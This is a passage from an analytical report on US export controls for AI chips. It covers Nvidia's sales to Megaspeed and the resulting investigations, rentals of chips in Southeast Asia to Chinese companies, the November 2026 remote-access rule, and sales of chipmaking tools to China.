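The source of the chips was a clearer warning sign. Megaspeed quickly bought $2 billion of them, mostly through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government had sanctioned for aiding China's military. The sanctions did not automatically cover subsidiaries that were separate legal companies, so Nvidia could still supply the American one. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* notes that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through such intermediaries, which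 makes individual chips hard to trace.

In December 2025 Bloomberg put Megaspeed's imports much higher, at 136,000 GPUs worth $4.6 billion, according to Crypto News Navigator. An eight-GPU server from the H100 generation draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so running all 136,000 GPUs in such servers would take roughly 170 megawatts before cooling. A supplier can compare that figure with the power capacity of the customer's sites. US officials had noticed that Megaspeed was importing more hardware than its disclosed data centres could hold.

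Megaspeed's ownership is disputed. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. In an October 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, the Office of Senator Tom Cotton said that most of Megaspeed's executives were based in China and that its chief executive, the Singaporean James Tan, lived in Shanghai. According to Thairath, Nvidia maintained that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that people outside China ran it. Under BIS's guidance, an executive's home address is a good reason to check where a company has its headquarters, though it does not determine the answer.

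### What the inspections found

Tom's Hardware reported that BIS inspected Megaspeed's site in Malaysia in late 2024 and found Nvidia servers and GPUs still sealed in shipping crates when they should have been running. There can be an innocent explanation, since new data centres often wait months for electricity. But at a rent of $2.50 an hour, leaving a GPU in a crate for six months loses its owner almost $11,000, nearly a third of the average import value of Megaspeed's hardware.

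On its own visits to Megaspeed's data centres in 2025, Nvidia saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs, although most of the Blackwell units had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's December report. In mid-November the company said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official declined to say whether the number in storage matched the number missing from the data centres.

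Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how reliable Nvidia's assurance is. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had shipped chips to China, and Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers.

Nvidia publicly vouched for the location of the chips five months after it had privately stopped sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Crypto News Navigator reports that another batch of Blackwells arrived in November, after the block. That batch could have come from a server maker's existing stock or from another Megaspeed site. If a server maker supplied it, Nvidia's ban on "any further sales or shipments" was less effective than its wording suggests.

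### The US and Singaporean investigations

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity, according to its 17 November joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That month BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

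Nvidia may have had an earlier warning. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had sought Megaspeed records in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). If that request went to Nvidia, the company waited about six months before it stopped selling to Megaspeed. Most of Megaspeed's Blackwell chips had arrived by about June 2025, probably after US investigators had started asking about it, because Nvidia began shipping the chips in volume only around the end of 2024.

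A request for records is a red flag by any reasonable reading of BIS's guidance. It does not forbid sales, though, and investigators may prefer that a supplier keep selling so that a suspect notices nothing. The most important gap in the public record is what Nvidia did in those months to resolve its doubts.

The handling of the US investigation is also in dispute. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had permitted the contact (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) reports that the Commerce investigation then stalled. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". The Justice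 Department took over the case at its own request, which suggests an ordinary handover, but the officials' account would be serious if documents confirmed it.

Singapore began a separate investigation in February 2025 into false declarations about server purchases, because it does not enforce other countries' export controls. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police are investigating whether they were then sent elsewhere. The ministry said that Supermicro, an American server maker, had given limited cooperation, and that repeated requests for US help since July 2025 had produced little.

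In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed declaration offences. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly playing down her role at Megaspeed and barred her from returning. On 24 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed that the investigation of Megaspeed and six other people was still open, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The case is about declarations in Singapore, so its outcome will not settle whether anyone broke US law.

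On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive controlled products. BIS will refuse such licences by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but did not say that they had diverted anything. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia's own block. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not acting sooner.

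### Huang's resignation and return

In October 2025, The New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies evade US export controls on Nvidia chips. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

The spying allegation remains unproven. Reuters could not verify it or reach Alice Huang for comment, and Beijing rejects it. Two sources told Reuters that she was probably an "asset", someone who shared information, rather than a trained spy, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says Huang left the company in August 2025.

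The relationship matters for compliance whether or not she worked for Chinese intelligence, because Nvidia's staff had to screen a customer whose chief executive was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. No evidence made public by early December shows that he interfered with that screening, and Nvidia blocked Megaspeed while he was in charge.

Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, at first said the board did not intend to bring Huang back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump publicly called for his return on 22 November, and the board reinstated him unanimously the next day. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead. Input from senior US officials had also left them confident that his return posed no national security risk.

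The decision did not clear Nvidia of compliance failures. A committee of independent directors is still investigating the reported intelligence effort against Huang. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but also urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). On 2 December a source told Fox Business that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia about Megaspeed, and that Nvidia was not the target (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026, *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company*).

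### Nvidia's defence and Huang's testimony

Nvidia's main defence is that the government never formally warned it. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List when Nvidia blocked it, and BIS had not sent an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Gioino (2026) notes in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that this defence is stronger if Washington suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and never told Nvidia to stop. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not share its concerns. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Lutnick for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025.

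The lack of a letter helps Nvidia only partly. It means BIS had not imposed a special licence requirement, but a seller can acquire knowledge from many other sources, including the customer's accounts, its own site visits and questions from investigators.

Huang's statements became more cautious over three days. In his prepared statement to House investigators on 1 December, he said he believed that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. The written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) for the Senate on 3 December omitted the claim of full compliance. In it, he said that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips and that he wanted to get to the bottom of recent reports.

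In both statements Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed" was diverting or would divert them. This denial does not cover sales made with awareness that diversion was highly probable, which would break the rules even if nobody at Nvidia had concluded that the customer was guilty.

The two parties describe the House interview differently. Meeks said Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority wrote in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, but would not say whether he stood by his May 2025 denial of any diversion. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records the same month, though it is unclear whether Huang knew of their request when he spoke.

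The Republican summary also says Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. He repeatedly said that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, called this "willful blindness". The head of a very large company may well not know how his staff screened one buyer, but it is harder to understand why Huang could not answer in December 2026, after weeks of public attention to Megaspeed and notice that Congress would question him.

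### Nvidia's new compliance measures

On 17 November, Nvidia created a board committee on export controls and national security. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. The committee will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. Nvidia's trade compliance and national security teams now report directly to it as well as to the chief executive.

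This change matters because Teter, who, by Huang's account, oversaw export compliance, had reportedly also helped run the lobbying for looser controls. The same executive was therefore responsible for finding diversion and for opposing rules that evidence of diversion would have made easier to pass. With a direct line to independent directors, compliance staff can raise concerns without going through an executive who has that conflict.

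Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to a different board committee, nominations and governance. A new vice-president will lead global intelligence, and the chief security officer now reports to Huang. Nvidia hopes its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, will detect chips that go missing after a sale.

These measures do little to change Nvidia's reliance on intermediaries. Megaspeed bought mostly from a server maker, which knew more than Nvidia about each order. More compliance staff will help only if Nvidia requires such partners to identify the final customer and stops supplying those that refuse. Nvidia had not announced such a requirement for all its partners by 3 December.

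At the hearing, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify selling chips to China, according to Hendrix. She also blamed the Trump administration for letting him put national security at risk. Huang told the committee that no company could stop smuggling alone and offered to share more information with the government. He was right that companies need help, but Nvidia could have asked for the government's help with Megaspeed before June 2025.

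### What prosecutors have proved in a smuggling case

In December 2025, the Justice Department revealed a smuggling case called Operation Gatekeeper on the same day Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China (The Wire China, 2026). Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export. The department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

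On 15 January 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid the same sum to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 GPUs, according to court documents quoted by The Wire China. Hsu falsely told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. The parties split the order into three parts, the first for 32 boards, or 256 GPUs. Hsu tried to export chips in February, but the order never went through.

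The payment and the lie about the user gave prosecutors strong evidence that Hsu knew what he was doing. By their account, Lenovo was the target of the deception. Cases like this are the easiest to prove, but they don't settle how many questions a supplier should have asked before accepting such an order.

According to Epoch AI, prosecutors have also indicted several people at Supermicro, an established server maker, accusing them of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that redirected them to China. By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. Neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed was publicly known to be among them.

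### Wilful blindness or ordinary failure

The US Supreme Court set out a test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case that drew on criminal law. A person must believe there is a high probability that some fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough.

Nvidia had reasons to be suspicious of Megaspeed by early 2025. Megaspeed was about two years old, had roots in a Chinese company and was buying billions of dollars' worth of hardware, largely through a subsidiary of a sanctioned group. If Teter's account refers to a request that Nvidia received, Nvidia also knew that investigators were interested. There is no public evidence that BIS told Nvidia about the sealed crates in Malaysia.

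Evidence that Nvidia deliberately avoided the truth is much weaker. Its staff visited data centres and warehouses, and it blocked Megaspeed before the government did. The visits Nvidia has described may all have come after the sales, too late to prevent a bad one, but a company trying to avoid the truth would be unlikely to have made them. Huang's failure to recall the details is also weak evidence, because it does not show what his staff knew or did.

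The financial motive also looks limited. Even if Nvidia had received the full $4.6 billion, Megaspeed would have accounted for 1.3% of its revenue in fiscal 2025 and 2026 combined. Blackwell chips were scarce in early 2025, so Nvidia could have sold them to someone else. The revenue at stake may have had more influence on what Nvidia was willing to say about smuggling. Acknowledging that smuggling was widespread would have strengthened the case for the export rules Nvidia was fighting, and Huang denied the problem until he had to testify about it.

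An ordinary compliance failure is therefore the most likely explanation on the public record. Nvidia seems to have relied too much on its intermediaries and reacted slowly to warning signs. Wilful blindness remains possible, and internal messages from the months before June 2025 could change the assessment in either direction. If Nvidia checked thoroughly in that period and received convincing answers, it may not have failed at all.

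Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Matching serial numbers against shipping records could show whether all 136,000 GPUs are still where they should be, if someone independent verifies the count. If they are, that would largely refute the allegation of physical diversion, but Megaspeed's ownership would still determine whether the original sales needed licences. If thousands are missing, investigators will have to establish when they disappeared and what Nvidia knew when it supplied them.

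## Renting chips to Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company can use AI chips without smuggling them into China by renting them in a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre and running its programs on them over the internet. This practice, known as remote access, was generally legal until November 2026, even when sending the same chips to China required a US licence. It brought revenue to American cloud companies and Asian neoclouds, and to Nvidia as their supplier.

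### Why export controls left renting open

BIS's regulations cover goods, software and technology that leave a country or change hands. A company that rents a chip receives none of these. It uploads its data and a program, the chip runs them, and it downloads the result. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

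The gap became much more important in October 2022, when BIS restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China but not rentals. In May 2025, BIS warned sellers that they might need a licence if they knew a data centre would use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, telling Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US restrictions. The House has passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and the AI OVERWATCH Act in the defence bill addresses the same gap.

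The chips still needed an owner without a Chinese parent company, so ByteDance could not have its Singaporean subsidiary import them. But a Malaysian or American company could buy them for a site in Malaysia without a licence and rent them to ByteDance.

### How the business grew in South-East Asia

Much of this computing takes place in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and Johor offered cheaper land and electricity nearby. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Johor could overtake Northern Virginia as the world's largest data-centre corridor within five years if it kept growing at the same pace.

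Chinese customers were only part of this boom, but Malaysia has a lot at stake. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet would have taken too long. They planned to train models on rented Nvidia servers and carry the results home. In November 2025, the newspaper reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, to use. Alibaba reportedly used Nvidia chips in Johor through Speedmatrix, one of the Megaspeed-related companies that BIS has since put on the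 Entity List. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the data centre belonged to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate.

### Oracle, ByteDance and Tencent

Oracle, an American software and cloud company, became one of the main providers. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) called Oracle's relationship with ByteDance the most underappreciated part of its growth and credited the partnership with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub.

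Neither company has published the size of their contracts, the number of chips involved or ByteDance's share of Oracle's revenue. DBTA's *Oracle to Invest More Than $6.5B in AI and Cloud Computing* reports Oracle's plan to invest that amount in a Malaysian cloud region. This gives some sense of scale, but the region also serves other customers. In its annual report for the year to May 2024, Oracle warned investors that its revenue and profit would suffer if it could no longer serve TikTok and could not quickly find other uses for the capacity. The warning concerned a possible TikTok ban in the United States, but it shows that a Chinese-owned customer had become large enough for Oracle to disclose the risk of losing it.

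According to Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025), Oracle planned to lease data centres on the Indonesian island of Batam from DayOne, a Singapore-based operator, at a site that could support at least 120 megawatts. The Exchange Asia's *Oracle Advances Indonesia Cloud Strategy with DayOne Partnership* describes DayOne as the international division of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company, and reports that ByteDance was its largest customer and Oracle its second largest. A company with Chinese roots can therefore own the building while an American company owns the computers inside it and a Chinese company rents the computing time. It is not public whether ByteDance was meant to use the Batam site. Before November 2026, US chip controls mainly concerned the American company in such an arrangement, because it received the chips.

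More is known about a contract that Oracle negotiated with Tencent. Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, describes a five-year agreement worth $7 billion for roughly 100,000 advanced AI chips in Oracle's South-East Asian data centres. The reports did not identify the chips, and neither company confirmed the deal. The reported terms imply:

**Annual payment: $7 billion ÷ 5 = $1.4 billion**

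**Per chip: $1.4 billion ÷ 100,000 = $14,000 a year, or about $1.60 an hour**

Tencent would have paid about 30% in advance, or $2.1 billion. That is $21,000 per chip, which would have covered much of the cost of the hardware. Such a large prepayment reduces the provider's financial risk but makes the contract more awkward to cancel.

The deal was modest for Oracle. An extra $1.4 billion a year would have equalled 2.4% of its $57.4 billion revenue in the year to May 2025, or about 14% of its cloud infrastructure revenue. Both percentages would have been lower by 2026, because Oracle was growing quickly. It also had a contract with OpenAI that press reports valued at $300 billion.

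The deal would have mattered more to Tencent. Several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s under Nvidia's licences, and the lease covered roughly ten times that number of chips. Tencent's executives had said they would use new capacity first to train larger models. The deal would not have appeared in Nvidia's Chinese revenue, which counts only the first buyer.

Oracle abandoned the plan by early November 2026 after US officials raised concerns, according to two people cited in EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026). The October reports described the agreement as signed, but the November ones called it a proposal, so it is unclear how firm the deal was. Oracle gave it up before BIS issued a rule against such leases. Oracle sells cloud services to the Pentagon and depends on Washington in many other ways,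 so defying the officials could have cost it far more than Tencent's business was worth.

### A neocloud with one large customer

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian neocloud, to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips. According to The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026), the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was then operating about $100 million of hardware.

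The project would therefore have made Aolani about 26 times as large. Even if all its existing hardware served other customers, ByteDance would have used about 96% of the total:

**$2.5 billion ÷ ($2.5 billion + $0.1 billion) ≈ 96%**

Aolani planned to buy the systems from Aivres, a server maker with ties to Inspur. Inspur is a sanctioned Chinese group whose American subsidiary also supplied Megaspeed. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that the chips would stay in Malaysia and ByteDance was discussing more capacity in Indonesia.

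| | Oracle and Tencent | Aolani and ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 100,000, type not disclosed | About 36,000 B200s |
| Reported value | $7bn in rent over five years | More than $2.5bn of hardware |
| Company holding the chips | Oracle | Aolani |
| Customer's weight in the provider's business | About 2% of revenue | About 96% of hardware |
| Last reported status | Dropped, November 2026 | Planned, March 2026 |

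Aolani has much more reason than Oracle to keep its Chinese customer. If ByteDance left, Aolani would have to sell nearly all its chips or find new users for them. This does not mean Aolani would break the law, and the plan was legal when the Wall Street Journal reported it. But a government that relies on providers to report suspicious use is asking Aolani to risk almost its whole business.

### The November 2026 rule

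BIS issued its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

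The rule makes the need for a licence depend on how a data centre will use the chips, with a limit of 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese and other D:5 customers. It does not reclassify renting as an export. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement also covers changes of use. If a data centre bought chips for European customers and later uses them to serve ByteDance above the limit, the new use can require a licence, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

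At the TPP values given earlier for the two chips, the limit works out as follows:

**H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5, so 760 chips exceed it**

**B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3, so 334 chips exceed it**

The first figure is equivalent to 95 servers with eight chips each, which draw about one megawatt before cooling. The Batam site alone could support 120 times that load. Five Blackwell racks with 72 chips each are enough to exceed the limit. Aolani's planned cluster would be about 108 times the limit, and INF Tech's much smaller one about seven times.

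The limit is also lower than the exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS has now formally withdrawn. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, that rule would have let a single buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under an exception for small quantities. That is about 1,700 H100s.

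A provider might try to stay below the new limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. To prevent this, BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A developer training one large model across four sites would need such links. But a provider could still rent a Chinese company 750 H100s at each of four unlinked sites, which might be useful for running finished models or training several smaller ones.

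The rule blocks large training runs by Chinese companies, but a single site below the limit can still complete some useful ones. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. With 759 such chips, the same training run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. V3 was one of the best open models of late 2024, but two years later it was far behind the leading models, which take much more computing power to train.

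Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS's stated aim is to hinder the training of advanced models. Recommendation systems in online shops and social media are exempt, which matters to ByteDance because TikTok uses such a system to choose videos. The exemption also complicates enforcement, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model, and a provider may not know which its customer is doing.

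The separate licence requirement for chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries applies regardless of the final customer. The exclusion for American companies depends on monthly reports from the exporter and, according to Morrison Foerster, covers only this country requirement. Oracle could therefore bring chips into Johor for a Malaysian bank without a licence, but it would still need one to serve ByteDance there above the limit. A Malaysian neocloud would need a licence in both cases. American cloud companies may lose Chinese customers under the rule, but they gain an advantage over local rivals in serving other customers.

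Data centres that already provided more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't may face restrictions on future chip purchases. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". If BIS tried to punish companies for those rentals, the companies would presumably cite BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014.

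### Reactions from lenders and governments

Banks reacted before BIS issued the rule. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported on 13 November that banking executives said lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. The Megaspeed scandal was then at its height, and new controls seemed likely.

A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients. He spoke anonymously and gave no data, so his estimate is better evidence of the industry's mood than of how much capacity will be built. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, said investors had become more selective but had not left. Projects that depend on Chinese customers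 would find it hardest to raise money.

Malaysia has tried to satisfy Washington without turning away Chinese investors. On 12 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). After the rule came out, he told operators to comply and said Malaysia would ask the United States to clarify how it applied to services for third parties. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence of data-centre tenants illegally re-exporting chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The ministry later arranged for operators to be told not to serve Megaspeed and the other blacklisted companies.

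Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position in parliament on 1 December. Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but it would not agree to bar Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and producing chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was speaking about manufacturing, so it remains unclear whether Malaysia would help enforce limits on Chinese tenants of its data centres. It has a strong reason to help, because countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements under the BIS rule. The United States is also Malaysia's largest foreign investor, though China is among the next largest.

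Beijing objected immediately. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" on 17 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. At the same time, China was keeping most of Nvidia's licensed H200s out of its market. The two positions are compatible if Beijing wants domestic data centres to buy Chinese chips while its leading developers train on American ones abroad.

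### Whether renting is safer than selling

Supporters of renting argue that it gives the United States more control than selling does. The provider keeps the chips and can end a customer's access in minutes, whereas a chip sold to China can work for years whatever the US government later decides. The provider also knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies could use this position to verify customers, keep records and enforce rules on AI developers. Chinese companies that rent also still depend on American suppliers and do not build up a stock of chips.

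The main weakness of this argument is that a customer can keep the models it trains. Training produces a file containing the model's parameters. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A customer could copy a file of that size in about 90 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. It could then run the model on Chinese chips, even if its access to the rented ones were cut off.

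The protection the switch offers therefore depends on what the customer is doing. A company that rents chips to answer its users' questions needs them every day, so the threat of disconnection gives the provider leverage. A company training a model needs them only until it finishes, so the provider has to recognise a forbidden training run and stop it before then. Large clusters leave little time to do this. Measured by TPP, Aolani's planned 36,000 B200s could perform as much computation in about 34 hours as DeepSeek used for V3. If the cluster were already running, it could do that more than sixty times in 90 days. Real training would be less efficient on so many chips, but a developer could still finish a large model before the February deadline.

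Providers can also see less of what their customers do than supporters of renting suggest. A customer that heavily uses thousands of closely connected chips for weeks is probably training a model, but the provider can't tell from this what the model is for. Customers encrypt their data and often insist on privacy, and a Chinese company can conceal its identity by renting through an intermediary from another country.

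Renting is still safer than selling for the same number of the same chips. A buyer in China, like a renter, can keep every model it trains, but it can also go on training new ones for as long as the chips last. Before November 2026, however, the two options differed in both the type and the quantity of chips available. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made licensed sales of the H200 and weaker chips possible, with a cap on volume. Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips, which they could not buy under that policy, in any quantity and generally without a licence. US export rules also did not require the provider to monitor what they did.

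BIS could use the new licence requirement to realise the theoretical advantages of renting. As a condition of each licence, it could require the provider to report large training runs while they are in progress and stop them on request. Oracle would probably comply, given how quickly it gave up Tencent's business. With a provider like Aolani, BIS would need its own access to the usage records, because reporting honestly could cost the company nearly all its revenue.

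## Makers of chip tools and design software: ASML, Applied Materials and Cadence

Chinese companies would have less reason to smuggle or rent Nvidia chips if factories in China could make enough good ones. To do so, the factories need machines and software that come mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. China accounted for 36% of revenue in 2024 at ASML and 37% in fiscal 2024 at Applied Materials, two of the leading suppliers. China's share of Nvidia's revenue over roughly the same period was much lower, at 13% by billing address or 19% by customers' headquarters. China accounted for only about 12% of revenue at Cadence, but Cadence is the only one of these companies to have pleaded guilty to a crime over its Chinese sales.

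### What the machines and software do

An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, too many to place by hand. Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software, such as Cadence's, to arrange the circuits, connect them and simulate the result. A factory then builds the chip in layers on a silicon wafer. Lithography machines print each layer's pattern with light, and other tools add, remove or measure material. Applied Materials makes many of these other tools, including ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

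The wavelength of the light largely determines how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print:

**Smallest feature ≈ 0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is about 0.3 times the wavelength of its light, divided by its numerical aperture. The aperture measures how wide an angle of light the optics collect, and 0.3 is a typical value for a factor that depends on the manufacturing process. ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines because they project light through a film of water, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so they can print features of about 43 nanometres. Its standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 12 nanometres.

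Only ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to ship any to China. Chinese factories can still print finer patterns with immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and causes more defects. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses this method for its most advanced chips, including AI processors for Huawei. The number of immersion machines it can buy and keep running therefore helps determine how many AI chips China can produce.

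### ASML's surge in Chinese sales

China's share of ASML's system sales, which cover new machines but not servicing or upgrades, fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. Reports of ASML's dependence on China often mix this measure with China's share of all revenue. For example, a timeline by Caixin Global (2026) gives 36% for 2024 and 33% for 2025, but the first figure is a share of all revenue and the second a share of system sales, so comparing them understates the decline in system sales.

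The table uses system sales up to 2025. ASML's forecast for 2026 refers to all revenue.

| Year | China's share | Approximate value | Main Dutch decision on exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% of system sales | €2.2bn | EUV machines already blocked |
| 2023 | 29% of system sales | €6.4bn | Licences required for newer immersion machines from September |
| 2024 | 41% of system sales | €8.9bn | Some licences withdrawn in January; licences required for older immersion machines from September |
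| 2025 | 33% of system sales | €8.1bn | Licences required for more measuring equipment from April |
| 2026 (forecast) | About 20% of all revenue | €8.9bn | – |

Chinese purchases rose fourfold during the two years when the Netherlands introduced its main controls on DUV machines. China's share reached 46% in the third quarter of 2023, just as the first of these controls took effect. Chinese companies had known about the rule for months, and Dutch licences still allowed them to receive some of the restricted machines until the end of the year.

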